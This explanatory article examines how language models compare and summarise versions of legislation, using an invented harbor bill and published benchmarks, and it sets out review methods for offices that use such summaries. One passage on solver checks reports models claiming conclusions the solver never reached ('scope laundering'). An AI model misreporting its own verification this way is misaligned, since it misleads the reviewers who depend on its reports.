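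A search for "vessel" would find section 7, but it wouldn't always show which provisions the change affects. A separate fisheries law might borrow its definition from the Harbors Act, so its rules would also start to cover sailboats. Another section of the Harbors Act might define "vessel" differently, so the change wouldn't affect that section. A language model could describe these effects in plain language, but it would need the text of the relevant laws and would have to interpret them correctly.

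Professional drafters find this difficult too. At the 2022 hearing *Turning an Idea into Law*, Noah Wofsy, then the House's deputy legislative counsel, told the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress that the most important and complex question is often how far existing law already covers an idea and how the new policy might affect how that law applies. A sailboat owner who read only the redline of section 2 would learn that a sailboat is now a vessel, but not that it needs insurance.

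## How language models describe the differences between two texts

A language model can explain effects that a redline leaves out, such as the sailboat owners' new duty to carry insurance. To get such an explanation, people either give the model both versions and ask what changed, or give it a redline made by other software and ask what the changes mean.

A model given both versions of a text has to find every change, match passages that have moved, decide which changes matter and state their legal effect. A redline marks the changes and sometimes the moved passages. The remaining tasks require judgment, and the model's interpretive defaults can affect them.

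### Four edits to a harbor bill

Suppose a committee makes four edits to an invented bill on harbor licenses.

| Section | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | "Vessel" means a ship, barge or ferry. | "Vessel" means a ship, barge, ferry or houseboat. |
| 3 | The agency may suspend a vessel's license if (A) the owner has an unpaid penalty; and (B) the vessel has failed an inspection. | The same, with "or" in place of "and" |
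| 4 | An owner who knowingly discharges waste from a vessel into a harbor is liable for a civil penalty of $10,000. | The same, without "knowingly" |
| 10, now 5 | The agency shall publish a report each year. | The same |

Three of the edits change what happens to somebody.

| Facts | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| A ferry passes its inspection, but its owner has an unpaid penalty | No suspension | Suspension possible |
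| A ferry owner empties a tank into the harbor without knowing it holds waste | No penalty | $10,000 penalty |
| A houseboat owner knowingly dumps waste | No penalty | $10,000 penalty |
| A houseboat owner empties a tank without knowing it holds waste | No penalty | $10,000 penalty |

The result in the last row depends on two edits together. A list of changes could describe each edit correctly and still leave a houseboat owner unaware of that result.

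A model could plausibly write, "The new version moves the annual report to section 5 and makes minor wording changes," which mentions only the harmless edit. It could also write, "Both versions license vessels, penalize pollution and require an annual report, so they are substantively the same," which compares the bills' topics instead of their rules.

The third account reads, "The new version adds houseboats, lets the agency suspend a license on either of two grounds, and renumbers the reporting section." Its error is harder to catch because a reader who checked the three statements against the bill would find them all true. It omits the removal of "knowingly", so the ferry owner would think she was still safe if she made an honest mistake.

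Even the renumbering is harmless only if no other provision refers to section 10. If another section began "Except as provided in section 10", that reference would now point to the wrong section or to none.

### Noticing removed text

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known measurement of whether models notice deletions. It gave 14 models a complete document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The 4,302 tests used poems, lists of numbers and proposed changes to computer code, but no legal text. The score uses the same formula as the word-overlap measure for summaries, with lines in place of words, so a model that lists ten lines when ten are missing, and gets seven right, scores 70 percent.

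| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |

Gemini had the best average score, 71.2, although a simple comparison program could find every missing line. Models did worse when fewer lines were missing. This is discouraging for legislation because a late amendment may remove a single phrase from a long bill.

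Added text was much easier to find than deleted text. Three of the models scored about 99.5 percent at spotting lines inserted into poems, and at least 86.2 percent on code. But the inserted lines came from *Harry Potter*, which stands out in a poem. A new exception in a harbor bill looks like the rest of the bill, so the gap between additions and deletions may be smaller there.

Fu and colleagues suspect that models miss deletions because of attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of its input. Deleted words leave nothing in the new version to attend to. When the researchers marked each gap with the words "missing line", the score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, run without reasoning, rose from 35.7 to 64.9 percent on code changes.

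A redline also marks deletions, so it should help a model notice them, though the experiment didn't test redlines. If a staffer pastes a redline into a chat window that drops the formatting, section 4 still reads "An owner who knowingly discharges waste", and the model may take the struck word "knowingly" for current text. Labeling the word in plain text, as in "DELETED: knowingly", avoids this.

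An amendment can delete text without quoting it, as in "Strike section 4." Rodilla, in *Large Language Models for Text Reuse*, a study of amendments in Spain, notes that older text-matching methods fail on these amendments and proposes using language models. A model would still need the original section 4 to describe what the amendment removes.

Later models may well detect missing lines more reliably, and many chatbots can now run a comparison program instead of relying on their own reading. AbsenceBench also tested only the removal of whole lines and didn't measure whether a missing line mattered.

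### Comparing contracts

An earlier test of whether models can compare meaning used contracts. *Enhancing Contract Negotiations with LLM-Based Legal Document Comparison* (Narendra, Shetty and Ratnaparkhi, 2024) describes how researchers at JPMorgan used GPT-4 to compare the bank's supplier contracts with its standard templates. They split each template clause into separate points and asked whether the contract supported, contradicted or didn't address each one. They then ran the comparison in the other direction to find anything in the contract that wasn't in the template.

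The harbor bill shows why the second direction matters. Every owner who had to pay a penalty under the first version of section 4 still has to pay under the second, because the second covers all discharges, knowing or not. The agency can also still suspend any license it could have suspended before. A program that checked only whether the old rules still held would find that they did and might call the versions equivalent. It would have to check the new rules against the old ones to find that the new rules reach more people.

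JPMorgan's system classified 96.46 percent of the points correctly, according to the bank staff who reviewed its answers. The researchers acknowledge that these reviewers may lack a trained lawyer's judgment. The test used 25 private contracts, so outsiders can't check the result.

A harder test a year later produced much worse results. For *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) used a model to plant flaws such as omissions, inconsistent terms and contradictory clauses in more than 7,500 US contracts. In the first task, four models received both the original and the altered contract and had to say, yes or no, whether the document contained any discrepancies.

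The researchers report accuracy, precision (the share of "yes" answers that were right) and recall (the share of flawed contracts the model flagged). These three figures can be used to calculate how often each model flagged contracts without a planted flaw. This table covers omissions that made a contract internally inconsistent, in the larger of the two contract collections.

| Model | Flawed contracts flagged | Other contracts flagged (calculated) | Correct answers |
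|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 49% | 81% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72% | 73% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 95% | 50% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 88% | 39% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash's high score in the first column is misleading because it answered "yes" to nearly everything. None of the four models did better than chance, and GPT-4o mini and Llama did worse than chance, which suggests a problem with the prompt or the data. Real contracts contain flaws of their own, so a "yes" about an unaltered contract may sometimes have been correct. Asking "What changed between these two documents?" would have been a fairer test of how well the models compare texts.

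In another task, the models saw only the altered contract and had to find and explain the flaws. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was also one of the four models tested, graded the explanations from 0 to 5. Average scores ranged from 3.5 to 4.4 for clarity and from 1.4 to 2.6 for completeness. The models weren't comparing two texts here, but their explanations had the same weakness as the third account of the harbor bill, which was clear to the ferry owner but incomplete.

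### Explaining amended statutes

The closest test to the work of a legislative office is a Japanese one. *LegalRikai* (Fujita, Naraki and colleagues, 2025) gave three models 25 real statutes before and after amendment, and asked them to summarize each change and explain what it meant for companies' contracts. In one example, Japan had replaced two kinds of imprisonment with a single new one. The amendment doesn't mention stock options, but if a stock option agreement cancels an employee's options when she is sentenced to either of the old kinds, it needs the new term.

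Two legal professionals scored each answer on three-point scales, which the researchers converted to a range from 0 to 1.

| What the reviewers scored | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers the main points of the change | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Describes the change accurately | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Covers the effects on contracts | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Describes those effects accurately | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
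| Leaves out irrelevant effects | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.32 |

Answers could earn partial credit, so a score of 0.64 doesn't mean that a model found 64 percent of the changes. Still, all three models often left out something important even when given both texts, and they did worse on the effects of the changes than on the changes themselves. The sample is small, and most of the researchers work for LegalOn Technologies, a legal technology company. The models date from 2025.

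The scores also don't show which edits the models missed. *Fine-Grained Semantic Comparison of Legal Documents using LLMs* (2026) introduces a benchmark better suited to this, with pairs of legal paragraphs in which people marked the differences in meaning.

### Which changes matter

A model comparing two texts has to separate important changes from trivial ones, because a list of every changed comma is of little use. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), which tests five models on German statutes, defines a change as substantive if it alters rights or obligations, requirements, deadlines, thresholds, percentages, amounts or jurisdictions. Applying this definition still takes judgment, and the researchers used a model to apply it when they built the test.

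The size of an edit doesn't reliably show how much it changes the law. *NitiBench+* (2026) measured how much models' answers to Thai legal questions suffered when the models received the current text of an amended law instead of the text in force at the relevant time. The harm came from changes to the rule and correlated only weakly with the amount of changed text. Yet a guide to State Affairs' *Bill Comparison and Redlining Tool* advises users to look at page counts first. It treats a bill that stays at four pages as an example of "minimal changes", and the harbor bill would also qualify.

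Moved text can mislead in the same way. State Affairs marks it in blue and tells users that large blue sections indicate reorganization, "not content changes". Suppose the harbor bill also said "This section does not apply to ferries", and the committee moved that sentence from section 3 to section 4. The words are identical, but ferries lose their protection from suspension and become exempt from the pollution penalty. A model that reports only the move leaves out this change in the bill's effect.

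A subtler error occurs when a model's default reading of an ambiguous phrase hides a change in meaning. Suppose the first version of the grant bill covers "hospitals and clinics that serve rural areas", and the second covers "(1) hospitals; and (2) clinics that serve rural areas". A model that read "that serve rural areas" in the first version as applying only to clinics would report only a formatting change. But the edit gives a city hospital a clear claim to a grant, where before its claim was doubtful. To report this, the model has to identify both readings of the old text.

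### Clarifying the law or changing it

The same problem affects how a model describes a change it has correctly found. Suppose a 2019 bill had replaced "and" with "or" in the safety valve, so that a defendant had to show he "does not have" A, B or C. On the checklist reading, any one of the three already disqualified him, so the edit would only have made the law clearer. On the combination reading, the edit would have disqualified thousands of people. A model that wrote "clarifies the criteria" or "tightens the criteria" would be taking a side in a dispute that the Supreme Court didn't settle until 2024. A longer, neutral description would say that the bill excludes defendants with any one of the three, and that courts disagree about whether current law already does.

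The change from "and" to "or" in the harbor bill doesn't have this complication, because the conditions don't follow a negative. A model that treated every such edit the same way would get one of the two bills wrong.

The effect of striking "knowingly" can also be unclear. With a civil penalty, the natural reading is that owners are now liable for honest mistakes. If section 4 created a crime, a court might still require some proof of a guilty state of mind, as US courts often do when a criminal statute doesn't include that requirement. The description "Removes the word 'knowingly', which may make owners liable for accidental discharges" would be accurate in both cases.

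### When the redline is incomplete

A model's explanation of a redline depends on the software that produced the redline. In one large run, the House's own program failed to complete about three in ten edits, so a model could realistically be given an incomplete redline.

*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) examined a related task, in which models checked whether answers cited the right version of a document, using a record of which document had replaced which. When the record had gaps, the models tended to defer to it and missed errors they had caught from the text alone. Calling the record unverified, or warning that it was incomplete, brought Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude most of the way back to how they had behaved without it, including the false alarms. The improvement wasn't statistically significant for Claude, which had missed fewer of those errors to begin with. Gemma, a smaller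 model, went back to catching at most 5 of the 13 it had missed.

The researchers don't claim that models defer to records in general, and a redline isn't the same as a replacement record. But a staffer who knows that some edits are missing should tell the model, since this takes only one sentence.

### Letting a model make the edits

Some researchers have had models apply an amendment's instructions to a law to produce the amended text, a task lawyers call consolidation. *Risks and Limits of Automatic Consolidation of Statutes* (Prior, Hof and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 908 pairs of amendments and laws from four major German codes. The models' results were 93 to 99 percent similar to the correct text. Only 50.3 percent matched it exactly after a single amendment, and 20.51 percent after a chain of them.

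Both results can be true because one word is a tiny part of a statute. Section 4 of the harbor bill has 20 words in its first version and 19 in its second. The word-overlap formula used for summaries gives the two versions a score of 2 × 19 / 39, or 97 percent, so a model that failed to strike "knowingly" would get a nearly perfect score. An exact match is too strict a test, since a stray space could make a correct text fail. But the experts who reviewed the German results found real errors, and the researchers recommend treating every output as a draft.

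Models do worse on chains of amendments partly because each amendment builds on the last. If a model got each step right half the time, independently, it would get two in a row right about a quarter of the time. A comparison based on a text with such errors would describe changes that Congress never made.

Models can also rely on the version of a law they learned in training. *BLT* (2023) gave models a passage of the US Code with one small but important change and asked for the relevant text. In 17 of 1,000 attempts, Claude 2.1 returned the original wording. That model is long out of date, but *Asking For An Old Friend* found that newer models applied superseded rules to questions about amended German law. The risk seems greatest for famous statutes, whose old wording a model may have seen many times.

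Silber (2023), in *Towards an Automatic Consolidation of French Law*, states that a consolidator should apply changes to the letter and not interpret them. His tool turns each amending text into a small program and runs it. A language model has no such restriction. If it is told to strike "President" and insert "Secretary" in a sentence where "President" appears twice, it could replace both and return the amended text without flagging the ambiguity.

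### What commercial tools offer

Several companies now sell comparisons written by language models. FiscalNote's *Compare Bills Instantly and Spot Differences That Matter* (2025) describes a redline combined with an AI assistant that summarizes what is "new, altered, or removed" between versions. In Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal research service, software similarly compares two versions of a statute, and a button produces a summary of the most substantive differences. Dito's *Bill Comparison* instead sends two bills, or a bill and a federal statute, to a language model.

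Plural's *How to view a summary of differences between two versions* explains how to generate a brief account of the key differences. The feature doesn't cover Congress, Washington, DC, Hawaii, Massachusetts or Tennessee. Plural says in *AI-Native Legislative and Regulatory Tracking Software* that every summary links to the source text so that users can verify any line. These links help users check the statements in a summary, but they don't reveal omissions, such as a failure to mention the word "knowingly".

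LexisNexis says that AI summaries in State Net, its bill-tracking service, may include "key changes from prior law or previous versions", but its *Innovation With Integrity* says the model may not refer to prior versions of the text. Both could be true for bills that print their own deletions and insertions, as many state bills do. For other bills, it is unclear how the model would learn what had changed. State Net also doesn't use AI to summarize documents under 1,500 characters, which would exclude a bill that only changes "may" to "shall".

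State Net and BillTrack50 both write a new summary for each new version of a bill. Comparing these summaries is a poor way to compare the versions. If an amendment adds or removes "knowingly" in a penalty clause and neither summary mentions the word, the summaries can match even though the penalty has changed. The summaries can also differ only because the model worded the second one differently.

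The State Net, FiscalNote and Plural documents give no error rate for their comparisons. BillTrack50 says that it tested its summaries extensively and is "very pleased" with their accuracy, but it gives no figure and advises customers to keep reading the full text of bills that matter to them. FiscalNote, by contrast, advertises that users can get to the implications without a manual, line-by-line review. LexisNexis says that its automatic summaries, including those for statute comparisons, help researchers decide whether a deeper review is necessary. Researchers could wrongly skip that review if a summary misses the decisive edit.

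## How reviewers can detect a changed legal meaning

Without published error rates, an office that relies on AI summaries or comparisons has to check them itself. Reviewers can read the summary beside the bill, but someone who has just read the bill can easily fill in the summary's missing conditions mentally. More structured checks reduce that risk, though each misses some errors.

### Testing a summary with cases

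Reviewers can apply a bill and its summary to the same sets of facts, choosing those most likely to expose a difference in legal result, because nobody can check every possible set.

1. List each condition in the clause: who qualifies, what they may or must do, when, and with what money.
2. For each condition, write a short case that only just meets it or only just fails it.
3. Have one person answer the cases from the bill, and another answer them from the summary without seeing the bill. Both can answer "yes", "no" or "unclear".
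4. Wherever the answers differ, reread the clause.

The grant clause covers States, tribal organizations and nonprofits "that serve rural areas", if Congress provides the money. Its hurried summary was "The bill gives grants to rural states, tribes and nonprofits", while the 16-word version stayed close to the clause's wording. The following shows whether each of four applicants could get a grant, assuming the health board counts as a tribal organization.

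| Applicant | Bill | Hurried summary | 16-word version |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey, which is mostly urban but has some rural areas | Yes | No | Yes |
| A tribal health board that works only in a city | Unclear | No | Unclear |
| A nonprofit that works only in Chicago | No | Unclear | No |
| A nonprofit that serves rural Iowa, in a year when Congress provides no money | No | Yes | No |

The hurried summary gives the wrong answer for all four applicants, and the 16-word version gives the right one each time.

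The health board example shows why reviewers need "unclear" as an option. If the only options were "yes" and "no", a reviewer who applied the qualifier to the whole list would answer "no" from the bill. The answer from the hurried summary is also "no", so comparing the two would not reveal the difference. It also helps to have two people answer from the bill separately, because disagreement between them suggests that the clause has two readings.

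None of the four applicants tests the word "may". Testing it requires a fifth case, in which a nonprofit meets every condition and money is available, but the Secretary still turns it down. The bill allows this, but the hurried summary suggests it doesn't. The method finds errors only in conditions for which somebody wrote a case, so its weakest point is the list in the first step. It is also slow, since a 22-word clause needed five cases and a 40-page bill could need hundreds.

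A chatbot can draft the cases, but it may omit the one that would reveal a reading it failed to identify. The evidence for the method is indirect. In Dong and colleagues' study of speech policies, a model's judgments of cases predicted people's disagreement better than its ambiguity ratings did.

### Requesting the summary many times

A reviewer can also ask for the same summary repeatedly, in a new chat each time, and count how many outputs adopt each reading. If a share *p* of a model's outputs contains the less common reading, the chance that *n* independent samples all miss it is

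P(miss) = (1 − p)ⁿ

For a reading that appears in 5 percent of outputs, ten samples miss it with a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent.

| Share of outputs with the less common reading | Chance that 10 samples miss it | Samples needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.6% | 6 |
| 20% | 11% | 14 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |

A few samples are enough when a model gives two readings about equally often, but not when it gives one far more often. If the less common reading appears in only a small share of outputs, a reviewer can divide 3 by that share to get roughly the number of samples needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

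A reviewer still has to sort the outputs. Fifty-nine summaries of one bill will differ in dozens of harmless ways, and a program that compares their wording would flag all of those differences. Sorting the summaries by how they apply to a specific case works better. For the grant clause, the reviewer could record whether each summary implies that the city health board can get a grant, implies that it can't, or leaves the question open.

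Varying the request matters as much as the number of samples, because a reading that appears in 5 percent of outputs under one prompt may almost never appear under another. Sixty requests spread over six prompts and two models are likely to reveal more readings than sixty identical ones. The formula is then only a rough guide, since *p* differs between prompts.

When the outputs disagree, the reviewer should check each reading against the text, because some readings will be mistakes. Agreement is harder to interpret because models learn from much of the same text and go through similar training. They can therefore share a default reading that a court would reject, as three chatbots did in *Deleon*.

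*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) offers some evidence that models resemble each other more than they resemble people. Three people and three models graded legal reasoning about European human rights cases. On how comprehensive the reasoning was, agreement was 0.41 among the models and 0.09 among the people, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Each model's scores correlated weakly with the people's average, at 0.16 to 0.33. Some of that weakness was unavoidable, because no grader could closely match the average of three people who barely agreed. But the models' agreement didn't come from matching the human graders.

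Setting a model to give the same answer every time doesn't help either, because it only hides the less common reading. The Department of the Interior (2026) similarly warns staff in its AI policy that more consistent output isn't necessarily reliable.

### Tracing each sentence to its clause

Reviewers can also check the summary one claim at a time. They number the bill's sentences and note which ones each claim rests on. If the claim must be true when those sentences are, researchers say the sentences entail it. Otherwise, the sentences either contradict the claim or do neither, in which case the claim is "neutral".

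An ambiguous clause implies a claim only if the claim is true under every reading.

| Claim in a summary | Qualifier limits nonprofits only | Qualifier limits the whole list | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits must serve rural areas | True | True | Implied |
| Tribal organizations must serve rural areas | False | True | Neutral |
| The Secretary must award grants | False | False | Contradicted |

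The second row presents one reading of an ambiguous provision as the only one. A strict reviewer would catch this, but a lenient one would approve the claim because it seems reasonable.

Software can do some of the linking between summary sentences and their sources. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) includes instructions for a model to label each summary sentence as faithful or not, list the source sentences behind that judgment, and give a reason. One model argues for the summary, another argues against it, and a third decides. The list of source sentences is useful even when the decision is wrong, because a person can check it quickly.

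However, models tend to be lenient about whether a clause supports a claim. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, tested five models on clauses from real nondisclosure agreements. In one example, a clause lets the recipient use information only for the purpose for which it was disclosed, and the claim is that the recipient can use it only for purposes stated in the agreement. Many readers would accept the claim, but the clause doesn't guarantee it, because the agreement may not state the purpose.

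Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly marked roughly four in ten neutral claims as implied. These errors occurred in 20 percent of all examples, and about 48 percent of the examples had neutral claims. DeepSeek-V3.2 made the same mistake on about a quarter of neutral claims, and a small Llama model on more than 60 percent. All five models made this mistake more often than the opposite one, marking an implied claim as neutral. It is also the more dangerous mistake in a bill summary, because it means approving a claim that holds under only one reading.

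People find the distinction difficult too. Two annotators trained in formal reasoning agreed on 81 percent of the labels, and most of their disagreements were about whether a claim was implied or neutral. When Wang and colleagues relabeled an older set of examples under the strict definition, by far the most common change was from implied to neutral, which occurred in 71 examples.

Even a perfect entailment check misses omissions. "The bill would create a grant program" follows from the grant clause under any reading, but it gives a tribal health board no useful information. The reviewer therefore also has to list every condition in the bill that the summary leaves out and decide which ones readers need. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) describes a similar check for software, which compares a statement of what a program should do with its formal version,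 clause by clause in both directions.

Debates are harder to trace than bills because the speakers' arguments matter as well as the outcome. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) matches the proposals in a European Parliament debate with those in its summary, then compares the arguments for and against each one. The method is a proof of concept, but it might also work for summaries of committee reports, which contain both rules and reasons.

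### Translating into logic and back

Logical formulas make the two readings of the grant clause explicit. Let S, T and N mean that an applicant is a State, a tribal organization or a nonprofit, and let R mean that it serves rural areas. With ∨ for "or" and ∧ for "and", the conditions for eligibility are:

- Qualifier limits nonprofits only: S ∨ T ∨ (N ∧ R)
- Qualifier limits the whole list: (S ∨ T ∨ N) ∧ R

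A program called an SMT solver can look for facts that make one formula true and the other false. Here it could return an applicant like the city health board, for which T is true and R is false. If a reviewer had one formula for the bill and another for its summary, the solver could generate a test case where the two differ, or prove that none exists.

The hard part is getting the right formulas, because a language model has to translate the legal text into logic and few legislative staff could check the translation. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) tries to solve this with a round trip. A model translates a rule into logic, translates the logic back into English, and then translates that English into logic again. Each step is a separate request, so the model can't see the original rule after the first step. The solver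 then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent.

The test covered 150 Texas traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. At first, between 45 and 67 percent of the rules passed, depending on the model and the subject. When a rule failed, the model identified which step had gone wrong and redid the work from there, up to three times, which raised the pass rate to between 79 and 86 percent. When Claude diagnosed GPT-5.2's failures, the pass rate reached 91 percent for traffic and 95 percent for wildlife.

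Passing is only a moderately good sign that a rule kept its meaning. A small language model separately compared each original rule with its English back-translation and flagged a change in meaning in about 16 percent of the rules that passed and 29 percent of those that failed. That model is unreliable on legal text, so one of the researchers also judged 25 of Claude's formulas without knowing which had passed, and found a minor flaw in 1 of the 14 that passed and in 3 of the 11 that failed. The other 8 failures were false alarms, at least about the first formula.

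The round trip can also miss omissions, a weakness that matters a great deal for summaries. If the first translation drops "knowingly", the word will be missing from both the English version and the formula produced from it, so the two formulas will match and the error will pass. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The check can also miss ambiguity. A model that translates the grant clause using the second formula might write back "States, tribal organizations and nonprofits, all of which must serve rural areas". Because that sentence is clear, the next translation reproduces the formula, and the check confirms a reading that the model chose.

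For each of 26 rules, at least one model failed with every repair method. These rules typically combined "and" with "or", contained exceptions, or had a numerical limit that depended on something else. In other cases, the logical vocabulary lacked a term the rule needed. The process could even reverse the meaning of an exception. The method also treats each rule as self-contained, although a bill's clauses often depend on definitions elsewhere.

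Another reason for caution is that the round trip scored lower than a rival check on mathematical statements, 0.65 against 0.85 on a combined measure of precision and recall, in a comparison cited by *claimcheck* (2026).

*FOL-Proof* (2026) replaces the second and third translations with a fixed program that works out the grammar of the English sentence and checks the formula against it. The method accepts more than one correct formula for an ambiguous sentence, which is necessary for the grant clause. It was almost perfectly accurate on tens of thousands of formulas and outperformed both round trips and model graders. But it was evaluated on established tests made up of simple sentences, and Wang and colleagues point out that some of these tests are a poor guide to real legal text. A statute with three exceptions and a cross-reference would be much harder to parse.

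A reviewer should also make sure that the solver ran. When Wang and colleagues asked models to write formulas and run the solver on them, the models often reported conclusions the solver hadn't reached, which the researchers call "scope laundering". The rate ranged from 15 percent for OpenAI's open model to 52 percent for Qwen (29 percent without the invalid outputs). Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more accurate when it reasoned about the formulas itself (83 percent) than when the solver decided (75 percent), so its own conclusions may be useful, but they aren't proofs. Keeping the solver's own output is an easy safeguard.

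Wang and colleagues propose, but haven't tested, a more modest use of the solver. When a clause doesn't imply a claim, the solver would find the smallest set of extra assumptions needed for the claim to follow, and a lawyer would decide whether to accept them. For the claim that tribal organizations must serve rural areas, the missing assumption is that the qualifier limits the whole list, so the lawyer would decide that one question instead of rereading the bill.

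### Using a model as the grader

Having a second model grade the summary is much cheaper. Chen and colleagues, in their report on Thomson Reuters's model, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade summaries of 3,269 congressional bills and 1,237 California bills against human-written ones. Claude scored them for accuracy, completeness, clarity, conciseness and invented content. None of these criteria specifically covers whether a summary has chosen between two readings of a bill.

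In some legal tasks, model graders now agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. For *Legal Research Bench* (2026), three attorneys and three models marked 341 points in answers to legal research questions. The attorneys matched their own majority view on 83 percent of the points. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.64, compared with 0.71 to 0.73 for the models. *LexRubric* (2026) used a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, which agreed with legal experts on 79 percent of points, with a kappa of 0.59.

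A grader given the correct answer tends to be strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), the grader agreed with people 88 percent of the time on questions about statutes. It rejected about 15 percent of the answers that people accepted, and accepted about 3 percent of the answers that people rejected. For a bill summary, false alarms are much less harmful than missed errors.

The results were far worse in an experiment with a Polish legal exam. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three models write a judgment for the exam that qualifies people to decide public procurement disputes. The official examining committee graded the judgments, and so did GPT-4o, which had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

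| Judgment written by | Use of legal provisions, out of 30: committee | Use of legal provisions, out of 30: GPT-4o | Total, out of 100: committee | Total, out of 100: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 28 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 | 28 | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 0 | 28 | 8 | 85 |

GPT-4o gave nearly full marks for legal provisions to documents that cited irrelevant or nonexistent provisions. It also barely distinguished the best judgment from one the committee found unintelligible. Its scores for style and language were much closer to the committee's. The committee said the judgments had looked convincing at first glance.

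These results are less contradictory than they seem. GPT-4o is much older than the graders in the 2026 studies, and three judgments are a tiny sample. The more successful graders also had a different task. They mostly decided whether an answer contained a particular point, while GPT-4o had to award up to 30 marks for a broad quality. If that difference matters, it is better to ask a grader "According to this summary, could a nonprofit that works only in Chicago get a grant?" than to tell it "Rate this summary's accuracy from 1 to 5." A lawyer can answer the same question from the bill, which gives the grader a correct answer to compare with the summary's.

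Graders may also do worse on text written by models, which is what they would be grading. *BenGER* (2026) tested this with answers to German legal problems. GPT-5.4-mini passed a statistical test of whether it could replace an expert grader on answers written by people, but failed on answers written by models. The correlation between its scores and human scores for whether the result was correct also fell, from 0.76 on people's answers to 0.62 on models' answers.

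An office can test a grader before trusting it by planting errors in good summaries and counting how many the grader finds. *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators* (2025) gives instructions for making a model insert specific kinds of error, such as a wrong action, a wrong person or organization, or a false link between two statements. For bills, the list should include "may" changed to "must", a dropped exception, a moved qualifier and a missing expiry date. A high score is encouraging but not conclusive, because real mistakes may be subtler than planted ones.

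### Deciding what people should review

Few offices can have a lawyer check every summary, so they have to choose. A random sample estimates how often the summaries are wrong. If reviewers find no errors in *n* randomly chosen summaries, the upper limit on the error rate, with 95 percent confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If reviewers find no errors in 100 summaries, the one-sided 95 percent upper confidence limit on the error rate is just under 3 percent. If they find none in 30, the limit is almost 10 percent. Lowering it to 1 percent takes about 300 summaries with no errors. A single error among the 100 raises the limit to 4.7 percent.

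A sample of 100 summaries with no errors found is still compatible with an error rate of about 3 percent, or about 300 faulty summaries in a Congress with more than 10,000 House bills. That limit assumes the reviewers catch every error. If they catch only half, it doubles to about 6 percent. Planting a few known errors in the sample gives a rough idea of how many they miss. The office should draw a new sample whenever the vendor changes the model or someone rewrites the prompt, since the old estimate may no longer apply.

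Random sampling is an inefficient way to prevent harm, because most of the summaries it selects describe minor bills. Lawyers should also check the clauses where a mistake would do the most harm, such as eligibility, penalties, deadlines and money. The rules that Amrollahi and colleagues' system could not handle suggest other priorities: exceptions, mixtures of "and" and "or", and limits that depend on another fact. A word search for "unless", "except", "notwithstanding", "subject to" and "knowingly" will find many of these passages in seconds. Summaries chosen in these ways shouldn't count toward the estimated error rate, because reviewers picked them for being likely to be wrong.

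Expert reviewers don't always agree, so one reviewer's approval is weaker evidence than it looks. In the German study, human reviewers' scores for the same answer differed by an average of 24 points. If two reviewers answer the cases independently, they can at least see where they disagree.

When the reviewers conclude that a clause has two readings, the published summary should include both. For the grant clause, it could add, "The bill doesn't make clear whether States and tribal organizations must also serve rural areas," followed by the section number. A tribal health board would then know which question to ask, and a legislator would know which phrase to fix. The note should appear only where the choice of reading would change the result for somebody, because readers will ignore warnings attached to every sentence. A general label such as "AI-generated, may contain errors" can't replace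 the note, because it casts equal doubt on accurate and wrong sentences.

### What parliaments' rules require

The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), an organization of 183 national parliaments, published its main advice on AI, *Guidelines for AI in parliaments*, in December 2024 (IPU, 2024). Each parliament can adopt or ignore the recommendations.

The IPU describes three kinds of human oversight, in which a person approves every decision the system makes, monitors the system while it runs, or oversees its wider effects on society. It also advises parliaments to define acceptable and unacceptable behavior, test for it, and give a named official or body the power to withdraw a system that fails. For generative AI, it recommends more frequent human checks and a channel for users to report problems.

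The IPU is stricter about risks. It says experts must be able to validate any AI output and the whole system must be auditable. It suggests testing summaries in a "lab environment" first and urges extreme caution about using AI in core legislative systems. The guidance doesn't specify how many summaries an expert should check or what counts as an error. Case tests and random samples could supply those details.

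The IPU also publishes proposals from individual parliaments, and one of them leaves out expert review. In the IPU's *Document summarization for enhanced accessibility and comprehension* (2024), the Italian Senate describes a website where a visitor requests a summary of a bill and immediately sees what a model writes, without any staff review. The system would record every summary, so staff could check a sample later, but visitors would already have read the summaries. The document is a plan and doesn't show that the Senate has built the system.

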